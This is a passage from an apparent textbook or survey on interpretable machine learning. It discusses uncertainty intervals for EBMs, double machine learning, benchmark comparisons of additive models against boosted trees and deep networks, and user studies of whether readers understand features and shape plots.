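Error bars on a shape plot are meant to show only how much the curve would change if someone trained the same kind of model on a new sample from the same source. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, found that the usual error bars for EBMs can be far too optimistic. They simulated 1,000 cases from known additive functions and retrained EBMs on 250 random resamples of the data to get intervals for the model's predictions. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% with 20.

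Fang and colleagues change the training so that they can calculate the uncertainty directly. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to the earlier ones, but theirs takes a running average. As the number of trees grows, the height of a curve at $x$ settles down to a weighted sum of the training outcomes, $\sum_i r_i(x)\, y_i$. If each outcome contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% interval is

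$$\hat f(x) \pm 1.96\, \hat\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i(x)^2}$$

In the same simulations, these intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time, but they were five to seven times as wide. The new model was also less accurate. Its typical error was 0.66 instead of 0.51 with 5 features, and 1.00 instead of 0.58 with 20.

The guarantee assumes that the true relationship is additive and has no sudden jumps, that the noise is equally large everywhere, and that no features are near-duplicates, which excludes severe concurvity. The theory covers numerical outcomes, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as death from pneumonia, to future work. Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, study a related additive model for exposures whose effects unfold over time. In their simulations, neural additive models recovered known response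 curves with less bias than standard methods and gave better-calibrated intervals for cumulative effects.

Even a perfect interval of this kind does not account for confounding. In the earlier fever example, a GAM without severity showed a false effect of 10 percentage points. If half the patients have a fever, the 95% interval runs from about 8.7 to 11.3 points with 10,000 patients and from about 9.9 to 10.1 with a million, so more data narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Error bars also do not account for the choice of algorithm. Two algorithms can produce different curves, each with narrow error bars.

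### Double machine learning

Some methods set out to estimate an effect from the start. In *double machine learning*, a researcher chooses one treatment in advance, lists the confounders, and uses prediction models only to remove their influence. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, apply it, among other cases, to a treatment $D$ that has the same effect $\theta$ on the outcome $Y$ for everybody, with confounders $X$. The procedure is as follows:

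1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one model that predicts the outcome from the confounders, $\hat\ell(X)$, and another that predicts the treatment from the confounders, $\hat m(X)$.
3. On the second half, subtract the predictions from the actual values. What remains is the part of the outcome and the part of the treatment that the confounders did not predict.
4. Estimate the effect by fitting a line through the origin to these remainders:
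$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big(D_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(D_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)^2}$$
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

Swapping the halves, or *cross-fitting*, keeps a model from being tested on data that it has partly memorised. The second model is needed because prediction algorithms deliberately smooth and shrink what they learn, which leaves some confounding behind. In the fever example, now with severity on record, if the outcome model underestimates the difference that severity makes by 10%, subtracting only its predictions before comparing patients with and without a fever leaves a false effect of 1 percentage point. Double machine learning, with a treatment model that is also 10% off, leaves about 0.14 points. The bias is this small because the errors of the two models multiply.

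The result is a single number. Klosin (2021), in *Automatic Double Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects*, extends the approach to a curve showing the expected outcome at every level of a treatment, such as a dose. People often take a shape plot to be this kind of curve. The method estimates the curve for one treatment at a time.

### EBMs as components

Niu, Nori and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, used EBMs to estimate how a treatment's effect differs between people. They tried three designs.

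The simplest trains one EBM with the treatment as an ordinary feature and compares its predictions with and without treatment. If the model is a GAM with an identity link, this difference is the step in the treatment plot and the same for everybody, so the design cannot show any variation. Another design follows the steps of double machine learning but replaces the constant $\theta$ with a function of the person's features. The last one trains an EBM for the probability of treatment, $\hat e(X)$, and another for the outcome with or without treatment, $\hat\mu(1,X)$ and $\hat\mu(0,X)$. It then gives each person a score:

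$$\hat\psi = \hat\mu(1,X) - \hat\mu(0,X) + \frac{T\,(Y - \hat\mu(1,X))}{\hat e(X)} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y - \hat\mu(0,X))}{1 - \hat e(X)}$$

Here $T$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others. The fractions correct the predictions using the actual outcomes, with more weight on people whose treatment was unusual for somebody like them. Among similar people, the average score is close to the treatment effect if either the outcome model or the treatment model is right. A final EBM predicts the score from the features. Its plots have the treatment's effect on the vertical axis, so a rising age curve would mean that the treatment raises the outcome more in older people, not that age itself raises the outcome.

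Niu and colleagues focused mainly on privacy, adding random noise during training so that the published models reveal little about any one person. In experiments on synthetic data, the noise reduced accuracy more in the designs with several stages than in the simple one. Most of the loss came from higher variance in the estimates, and little from bias. A causal reading of all three designs still requires two of the earlier conditions, overlap and no unrecorded confounders.

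### Causal additive models since 2025

Additivity can itself be a causal assumption. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models (2025)* considers an outcome that is a sum of separate contributions, one from each action together with that action's own confounders $C_k$. The paper proves that the effect of several simultaneous actions is then also a sum:

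$$E[Y \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_K)] = \sum_k E\big[f_k(a_k, C_k)\big]$$

This could save many experiments, because researchers could change one variable at a time and add up the results. This approach would fail for the two drugs that harm the kidneys only in combination, because each drug would appear harmless in a separate trial of patients who take nothing else.

A causal forest is a collection of trees that estimates how a treatment's effect varies. To make these estimates readable, Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, split them into single-feature and pair terms, much as purification does. They prove that these terms approach the true ones as the data grow, under the standard assumptions for causal forests, and report recovering them accurately on simulated data.

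*Splitting the Difference* (2026) compares several forest methods on simulated data, including designs where some features affect both the treatment and the outcome but not the size of the treatment effect. The methods are given these confounders, so the simulations test how well each method uses them. They don't show how a method would perform if a hospital had failed to record one.

*Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2026) has the more ambitious aim of learning the causal diagram from data. Methods of this kind arrange the variables so that causes come before their effects, fit an additive model of each variable on the earlier ones, and remove the arrows whose curves contribute little. With curves made of flat steps, like an EBM's, removing arrows was faster and the recovered diagrams were not significantly worse. But these methods usually assume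 that the data contain every common cause, which is the hardest condition to meet for a causal reading.

In all these methods, the causal claim depends on the study design and the assumptions, not on the model's transparency. Double machine learning works the same way with random forests that nobody can read. Readable components do help with checking. An EBM that predicts treatment shows which patients almost always receive it, and a doctor looking at its plots may notice that an important reason for treatment is missing from the data. If severity is missing in the fever example, double machine learning estimates an effect of 10 percentage points, as the simple GAM did.

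## Benchmarks on tables, images and speech

On real data, requiring a model to be additive usually reduces accuracy only modestly when the inputs are tables of meaningful features, and on some of these datasets it doesn't reduce accuracy at all. The loss is very large when the inputs are raw pixels.

### Hospital records in 2015

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on two medical tasks: predicting deaths from pneumonia, and predicting which discharged patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The second dataset was much larger, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The figures are AUCs:

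| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The pair terms added less than 0.004 to the AUC on either task, so most of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves. On the pneumonia data, the logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had set by hand, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression.

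The comparison does not include a neural network. In the 1990s, neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they were probably at least as accurate as the GA2M. The table supports the claim that a readable model can match boosted trees on hospital records, but it does not show that the GA2M was the best model available.

### Boosted trees

Ordinary boosted-tree programs, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, let each tree use several features, so they can learn interactions that a GAM cannot. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) compared XGBoost with an EBM that had no pair terms, averaging the AUC over 1,000 random splits of each dataset.

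| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM without pair terms | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.821 |

XGBoost beat the EBM on all six datasets, by between 0.001 and 0.023. But replacing logistic regression's straight lines with curves closed at least 60% of its gap to XGBoost on each dataset. The EBM also beat a random forest on four of the six. Neural additive models seem to perform about as well as EBMs. In the paper that introduced them, *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021), both kinds of model were within about 0.015 AUC of XGBoost on intensive care data.

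These datasets are small and much used. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only the 51 they considered realistic prediction tasks on tables. They tried 200 random settings for most methods, then combined the best settings into an ensemble. They summarised the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 400-point lead means that a method should win ten comparisons for each one it loses, and the rating of an untuned random forest is set at 1,000.

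| Method, tuned and ensembled | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 76% | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1292 | | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 37% | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 10% | 30.6% |

The win rates follow from the ratings and make the EBM look weak, because a method can win often by tiny margins. The last column better shows the size of the loss. If an EBM's AUC is 0.800, its error is 0.200, and a reduction of 14.4% would bring the AUC to 0.829. For LightGBM, the corresponding figure is 0.817. Choosing the readable EBM over LightGBM would therefore lower AUC by something like 0.01 on a typical table, although the average hides large differences between datasets. The EBM had the best result of all on one of the 51 datasets.

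Two details favour the EBM slightly. The benchmark failed to enforce its one-hour training limit on the EBMs, which affected a small fraction of the runs. The ensemble is also harder to read than a single EBM, and it is no longer exactly additive in log odds if it averages probabilities. The EBM's rating was 1236 with only the best setting.

Tuning matters more to the comparison than either of these. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM practically tied, scoring 1202 and 1206. Tuning and ensembling then raised LightGBM by 326 points and the EBM by 90. A study that leaves its boosted trees untuned will therefore tend to find that readable models perform just as well. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a new additive model, ran XGBoost with default settings, so its comparison with additive models may understate how well XGBoost can perform. Its comparisons among additive models are more informative.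 On Bikeshare, a dataset of bicycle rentals, the new model beat standard GAMs by a large margin and came close to GA2Ms. Single-feature curves evidently miss something important there, probably that the effect of the hour depends on the day, since commuters produce a rush at eight in the morning on working days but not on Sundays.

### "No strict trade-off"

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other methods, including random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks. They tuned their models in 68,500 runs over twenty datasets and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. A smaller 2022 study of five GAMs and six other methods on twelve datasets reached much the same conclusion, according to a summary by the Montreal AI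 Ethics Institute.

This can be reconciled with TabArena. A strict trade-off would mean that the readable model always loses, so a few datasets on which a GAM wins or draws are enough to refute it. The TabArena ratings summarize performance across datasets, and on average the EBM loses. Trying seven kinds of GAM also gives additive models more chances of a good result than trying one.

Comparisons that researchers made for their own purposes gave similar results. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) collected 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to win when there were more cases and more features, as expected from the theory of learning rates, but their advantage shrank over the years. However, most of these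 networks were plain multilayer perceptrons, which are weaker than the designs at the top of TabArena.

A GA2M can also gain accuracy by including every pair of features. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built such a model from splines and ran it, without tuning, on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. It came 7th of 32 methods in classification and 11th of 29 in regression. They describe both results as in the top third, but the regression result falls just outside it. These are good results, though few people will look at a heat map for every pair. Also, only 39 of the 300 datasets meet TabArena's standards for a benchmark.

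In their other experiment, Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing region, whereas benchmarks normally test on a random sample of the same data. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for regions that were hard to predict. Both the GA2M and LightGBM did worse than on random test cases, but the GA2M's $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, fell less on 18 of 22 datasets. On average it fell by 0.25 less, but two datasets account for most of that difference, and the median difference is about 0.12.

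If this result holds up, a comparison on random splits can understate how useful an additive model is in a new setting. The result may not carry over to EBMs, because smooth splines continue a trend across a gap in the data, whereas an EBM's curves consist of flat steps, as LightGBM's trees do. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared their model only with LightGBM.

### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate method for many tables. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. It takes the training rows of a new dataset, along with the rows to predict, and returns predictions without further training. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that one of these models, TabPFNv2, was well ahead of every other method on datasets within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 features.

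Progress since then has been fast. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a TabArena rating of 1866 for the newest version of TabPFN, compared with 1631 for the version described four months earlier in *TabPFN-3* (2026). The 235-point gap means that the new version should beat the old one about 80% of the time, which is also how often the tuned LightGBM should beat the EBM. In November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reported first place on eight benchmarks, including TabArena and TALENT. Developers have an interest in reporting good results for their own models, but *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a competing model, also ranks Kumo first of 99 methods, with a rating of 1957, compared with 1859 for TabPFN-3.5.

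The EBM's Elo rating of 1292 can't be compared directly with these numbers, because Elo ratings depend on which methods are being compared. Still, the accuracy gap between an EBM and the most accurate method has almost certainly grown since 2025, because other methods have improved. An EBM is as useful as it was before. In 2015, it was fair to describe GA2Ms as "as accurate as the best black box" on two hospital datasets, but that description is now out of date as a general claim about tabular data.

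### Single pixels

Erickson and colleagues excluded at least 16 datasets because they consisted of images of handwritten digits or letters. Older benchmarks had treated these images as tables with one column per pixel, an approach no one would choose for reading digits today. Those older experiments are still useful here because they directly compare additive models with neural networks.

The best-known digit collection is MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 grey pixels. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) report that a linear classifier on the raw pixels got 12% of the test digits wrong, while their convolutional network, LeNet-5, got 0.95% wrong. A modern logistic regression gets about 8% wrong. A GAM could hardly do much better, because nearly all the pixels are black or white, and a curve fitted to only two values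 is no more flexible than a straight line.

They also tried a classifier that used squares and products of 40 weighted sums of the pixels. Multiplied out, its formula contains only single pixels and products of two pixels, so it is a restricted GA2M, but with 306,936 possible pairs, nobody could read it. It made 3.3% errors. Pair terms thus removed most of the linear classifier's errors, but the network still made fewer than a third as many errors as the classifier with pair terms.

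Digits are an easy case, since they are centred, upright and all the same size. The photographs in CIFAR-10 show objects such as frogs and lorries in varying positions. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, quote an accuracy of 37.3% for a linear classifier on raw pixels, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. By 2015, convolutional networks classified about 94% of the photographs correctly, and by 2020 the best image models exceeded 99%. A GAM would probably do somewhat better than a linear model here, because it could give medium brightness the highest score. No published test of an EBM on these pixels seems to exist, so the size of that improvement is unknown, but it would have to be very large to bring a GAM close to the accuracy of convolutional networks.

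### Adding up patches

Coates, Lee and Ng's main classifier also works by addition. They took many random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from the photographs and used a standard clustering algorithm to find 4,000 typical ones, such as edges at various angles and blobs of colour. They then described every patch in a photograph by how similar it was to each typical patch, added up the similarities within each quarter of the picture, and trained a linear classifier on the totals. The score for "frog" is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each patch. The classifier was correct on 79.6% of the photographs, more than twice as many as the one that adds up pixels.

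Brendel and Bethge (2019) took the idea much further in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. ImageNet contains over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, such as the different breeds of dog. Their model, *BagNet*, works as follows:

1. It cuts the photograph into small overlapping patches, for example of 33 by 33 pixels.
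2. A deep network looks at each patch separately and gives it a score for every class. The network is the same for all patches and has no information about where in the picture a patch lies.
3. The model averages the scores over all the patches, and the class with the highest average wins.

The usual measure on ImageNet is how often the right class is among a model's five best guesses. With patches 33 pixels wide, BagNet reached 87.6%, compared with about 93% for ResNet-50, the ordinary network from which Brendel and Bethge derived it. With patches 17 pixels wide, it did about as well as AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition started the deep learning boom.

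BagNet cannot use the arrangement of the patches. Cutting up a photograph and shuffling the pieces would not change the contribution of any patch that stayed intact. The gap between BagNet and ResNet-50 therefore measures the accuracy lost by adding up evidence from different places without letting the places interact, which is five or six percentage points. The comparison between pixels and patches on CIFAR-10 shows a far larger loss when the parts are too small to mean anything. Adding up evidence loses little accuracy once something else has handled the interactions inside each part. In BagNet, a deep network does this by combining the 3,267 numbers in each colour patch of 33 by 33 pixels.

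That also determines how much of BagNet a person can read. The patch scores add up exactly to the result, as the terms of a GAM do, so a heat map of them shows precisely how much each part of the photograph contributed. Such maps showed, for example, that the model often recognised a tench, a large freshwater fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to pose with their catch. This is the same sort of discovery as the asthma curve. But the map does not explain how the network arrives at a patch's score, and nobody can draw a shape plot with 3,267 axes to show it.

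BagNet was five or six percentage points less accurate than a network from 2015. By 2022, the best models' first guess was correct for 91% of the test photographs, a higher share than BagNet got right with five guesses.

### From spectral features to waveforms

For decades, speech recognition engineers supplied the interactions by hand. They cut a recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and calculated each slice's energy at each frequency. They merged the frequencies into a few dozen bands, narrow for low tones and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing, and took the logarithm of each band's energy. The energy at one frequency is the square of a weighted sum of samples, so it contains products of pairs of samples, which a GAM of the raw waveform lacks.

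Speech recognition performance is usually measured by the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, reported that replacing the older statistical models with deep networks cut the error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 23.6% to 16.1%. Both systems used hand-designed spectral features, so the improvement came from how the network processed them.

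Networks trained on waveforms took longer to become competitive. Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the Speech Front-end With Raw Waveform CLDNNs*, matched spectral features for the first time with a network of this kind, using more than 2,000 hours of speech. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, error rates then fell quickly:

| System | Input | Clear recordings | Difficult recordings |
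|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech's first baseline (2015) | Spectral features | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Conformer (2020) | Spectral features | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (2020) | Raw waveform | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Canary-Qwen (2025) | Spectral features | about 1.6% | about 3.1% |

All four are deep networks. Wav2vec 2.0 had also trained on tens of thousands of hours of speech without transcripts, so its small lead over Conformer may not be due to using the raw waveform. Many of the best systems still start from spectral bands, but they no longer put a simple model on top.

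No one seems to have published a test of a GAM on raw speech. A natural test would sort one-second clips by the word they contain, because a GAM predicts a single outcome and not a sentence. The closest evidence comes from *SUPERB* (Shu-wen Yang, Po-Han Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that trains the same very simple classifiers on different features. In one task, the features are averaged over the clip and a linear classifier chooses among twelve categories.

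This classifier was correct 8.6% of the time with spectral features, about as often as guessing, and 96% of the time with features from wav2vec 2.0. In another task, a linear classifier had to identify the individual sounds of speech. Its error rate was 82% with spectral features and under 6% with wav2vec 2.0 features.

As with images, a weighted sum works very well on features from a deep network and very badly on simple measurements. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated here, because averaging over the clip discards the order of the sounds, and because the wav2vec features for one moment draw on the whole recording while the spectral features cover only a single slice. A linear model of the spectral features with a separate weight for each moment would surely beat guessing. But it is hard to see how a GAM of raw samples could succeed where a linear model of spectral bands fails this badly,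 because the bands already contain products the GAM would lack.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict, and that people who want good predictions should accept complicated models. His main example was the random forest, which is far more accurate than a single decision tree and impossible to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the idea that this trade-off is necessary a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she makes three main points:

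- When data are structured and have meaningful features, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well once somebody has prepared the data properly.
- Data analysis is a process with many rounds. People who can read a model notice mistakes in the data and correct them, so they may end up with better predictions than people who cannot.
- A dataset usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and with so many to choose from, it is likely that at least one is readable.

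Older work supports the first point. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. Whether the remaining 10% matters depends on the use. For a bank with a million loans, a 0.01 increase in AUC may be worth a lot of money.

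TabArena is the best evidence against Rudin on tables, since tuned boosted trees and networks beat the tuned EBM on most of its datasets. But it does not test her argument about repeated rounds of analysis. Erickson and colleagues ran every method on each dataset as they found it, without creating new features, and they acknowledge that new features could raise accuracy and change the ranking. No leaderboard covers projects in which doctors read the plots, find that a zero means "not measured" and recode it. Rudin's argument would be stronger if somebody had run such a project as an experiment, with one team using readable models and another using black boxes on the same raw data.

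*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model, moving through GAMs to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step, which is useful advice on either view. For tabular data this takes an afternoon, and it shows how much predictive performance a simpler model loses on the dataset in question, which an average over 51 other datasets can't show.

The disagreement over images and sound is partly about what counts as interpretable. Weld and Bansal expected intelligible models, by which they meant linear models and GA2Ms, to do far worse than deep networks on such data, and measurements on raw inputs support this expectation. Rudin, who does not propose a GAM of pixels, argues that researchers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define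 there.

Her example is a network she developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs that it has stored as typical, such as the head of a particular bird species, and adds up the weighted similarities to reach a decision. On a collection of 200 bird species, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary networks it was based on, and in some cases slightly higher.

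Perception tasks therefore do not require a model that is opaque from end to end. Both this network and BagNet finish with a sum that anyone can check, though they lose a few points of accuracy. The values in that sum still come from a deep network. A person can see that the network scored two birds' heads as similar, but the score need not match what a person means by "similar". Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, could considerably change the network's similarity score for two parts.

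## Studies of people: whether readers understand the features and plots

Readers can understand a sum of contributions only if they know what the features stand for. For example, a GAM that predicts the risk of death in hospital might have two plots with the same shape, flat at −0.3 and then climbing to +0.4. One has the patient's age on the horizontal axis. The other has the 17th coordinate of an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network has produced from the doctors' notes.

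A doctor can check the age curve against her experience. If it starts to climb at 60, she can ask whether treatment changes at that age, and she can picture patients just younger and older than that. The curve for the embedding coordinate starts to climb at 0.2, and nobody knows what sort of patient has that value. Both plots show exactly how the model uses a feature, but the embedding plot doesn't show what the feature means. If the coordinate is high when the notes mention asthma, its curve may contain the same dangerous pattern as the asthma plot, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

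Hand-made features can cause the same trouble. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, and that they then lose the transparency people claim for them. He calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and *simulatable* if a person can work through a whole prediction in reasonable time. Heavily engineered features make a linear model less decomposable, and very many features make it less simulatable. Lipton's example is his earlier work on hospital time series, where linear models performed nearly as well as recurrent neural networks only with features that made them no longer decomposable.

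Suppose a monitor records a patient's pulse every hour for two days. A recurrent network, which processes a series step by step, can use the 48 readings as they are. A linear model may need their minimum, their variance on the second day and their slope over the last six hours. The weight on the variance is a single clear number, but few nurses could say whether it should be positive.

GAMs weaken this argument but don't refute it. Much of the feature engineering that linear models need is cutting a feature into ranges or taking its logarithm, and a GAM learns these nonlinear effects by itself. But someone still has to turn a series of readings into columns. Lipton also argues that the inputs of deep networks are at least intuitively meaningful, which is true of hourly pulse readings but hardly of single pixels.

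### What different readers need

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 defined the term, often just as features that a person had chosen. Only one measured how interpretable the features were, by asking 35 online workers to calculate feature values from a formula.

Their own evidence comes from five projects with experts who had no training in machine learning. In the project closest to a GAM, a linear model with more than 400 features gave each report of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. Social workers saw the features' contributions next to the score while deciding which cases to investigate. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen the features by hand and described them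 in plain English. The social workers struggled with wordings such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and some features, such as those about food aid, seemed to them unrelated to abuse.

From these projects Zytek and colleagues derive a list of properties that a feature may need. Three of them matter mainly to developers: a feature should be correlated with the outcome, be in a format the model accepts, and be in the form that gives the best predictions. Most of the others concern the reader:

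| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | No codes that users don't know | "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The wording users find most natural | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a relation to the outcome | Missing dates of birth, as a sign of lower risk |
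| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | A filled-in value that looks like a measurement |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recalculate the value | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the predicted risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". She understood the feature but not why it should matter. A missing value can be informative, like the unmeasured blood urea nitrogen in the pneumonia data, but a reader has to know why it is missing.

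Readers in some fields preferred broad features, while those in others wanted the raw data. For online courses, the most useful features were broad concepts such as "participation", which combines measures like hours of video watched and homework attempts. Six clinicians who worked with predictions of complications after heart surgery found averages less helpful than the original signals, such as the full pulse trace. Security analysts preferred the raw network logs because they had to investigate the internet domains that a suspicious computer had contacted. Satellite engineers asked to see which readings were real and which the software had filled in. Marking filled-in values would also have helped readers of the intensive-care model whose risk curve dipped at the average P/F ratio.

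These observations come from the researchers' own projects, and the paper reports no controlled comparison between two versions of the same features. They still show that a plain-English label is not enough to make a feature understandable, even in a linear model.

### Features for the model and features for the reader

Zytek and colleagues recommend translating features back into the reader's terms after training. For a GAM, some translations are exact. If a developer trains the model on the logarithm of creatinine, the software can label the axis in ordinary units, because $f(\log x)$ is still a function of $x$ alone. The software can likewise combine separate yes-or-no columns for each marital status into one plot with one score per status.

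Other translations lose information. If the model uses a weighted combination of age and body weight, no curve over age alone can show its effect. To relieve overloaded screeners, Zytek and colleagues suggest combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. A single curve over that total is exact only if the model adds the same amount for each referral, whatever its type. Zytek and colleagues also warn that a developer could deliberately hide the effect of race inside a broad concept such as "socioeconomic factors".

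The alternative is to train the model on the reader's categories from the start. One small test of this comes from the pneumonia data, where the GA2M lost about 0.01 of AUC when Caruana and colleagues trained it on the ranges that medical experts had set for logistic regression. For age, the experts had chosen ten ranges, including 64 to 68 and 84 to 88.

Some of the loss may come from grouping ages into ranges. On the age curve for the original values, the score rises from +0.20 at age 82 to +0.35 at 86, but with ranges, everyone from 84 to 88 has the same score. The two jumps that Caruana and colleagues found puzzling, at 67 and 86, each lie inside a range, so a model trained on the ranges could not have shown either at the right age. The size of the loss is uncertain because the comparison used a single test set of 4,352 patients, an estimated 470 of whom died.

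This 0.01 difference comes from fixing in advance the points where the risk can change, not from making the feature more readable, since doctors understand age in years at least as well as ten age brackets. Ranges help readers when the boundaries mean something to them, as with the child-welfare screeners, who relied on stages such as infant, toddler and teenager. A developer can train on age in years and still mark those stages on the axis.

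### Too many plots to read

Understandable features don't help much if there are thousands of them. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Reading every term's plot would take about 74 hours at one minute each. They printed plots for half of the 56 terms in their pneumonia model, but for readmission they discussed three patients and the six terms that most raised each patient's risk.

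One patient had a predicted 30-day readmission risk of 93%. The six terms shown for this patient were all drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects, and Caruana and colleagues infer that a cancer may not be responding to treatment. The six contributions add up to 1.54 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. But 8.9% of all patients in the data were readmitted within 30 days, and going from that rate to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9 in log odds. Around two-thirds of that increase therefore comes from terms that the paper does not show.

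Another patient, also at 93%, had four top terms that were overlapping counts of hospital stays: ever, and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Each contributed between 0.21 and 0.31, and together they tripled the odds. Somebody who looked at only one of these plots would greatly underestimate how much the model relies on earlier stays.

The third patient's risk was 8.7%, about average. Her six listed terms add 0.20, so the remaining terms must subtract about as much, but a list of what raises the risk doesn't include those. One of the six is "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", with a value of 3. Caruana and colleagues describe it as a benign tumour, which contradicts the name, and do not explain what the 3 means. Evidently, even the people who build a model with thousands of features can find some of them hard to interpret.

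"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" acknowledges that experts cannot examine all 4,456 terms carefully. It recommends sorting the terms by importance and says that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction but a poor way to find unexpected mistakes, and finding such mistakes was the reason for preferring readable models in the 1990s. The plots for the three patients cover at most 18 terms. If a pattern like the one for asthma concerned a rare disease, it could be far down the list, and a doctor would see it only when a patient with that disease came up.

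### Can data scientists read the plots?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested eleven data scientists at a large technology company, who might be expected to read shape plots well. Each had a printed tutorial and explored a model of census incomes, six with a GAM from InterpretML and five with SHAP plots of boosted trees. The research team included Caruana and two developers of InterpretML, so it had no obvious reason to find fault with the software. The researchers had planted problems in the data or built them into the questions, and they gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

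| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours come in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 of 11 |

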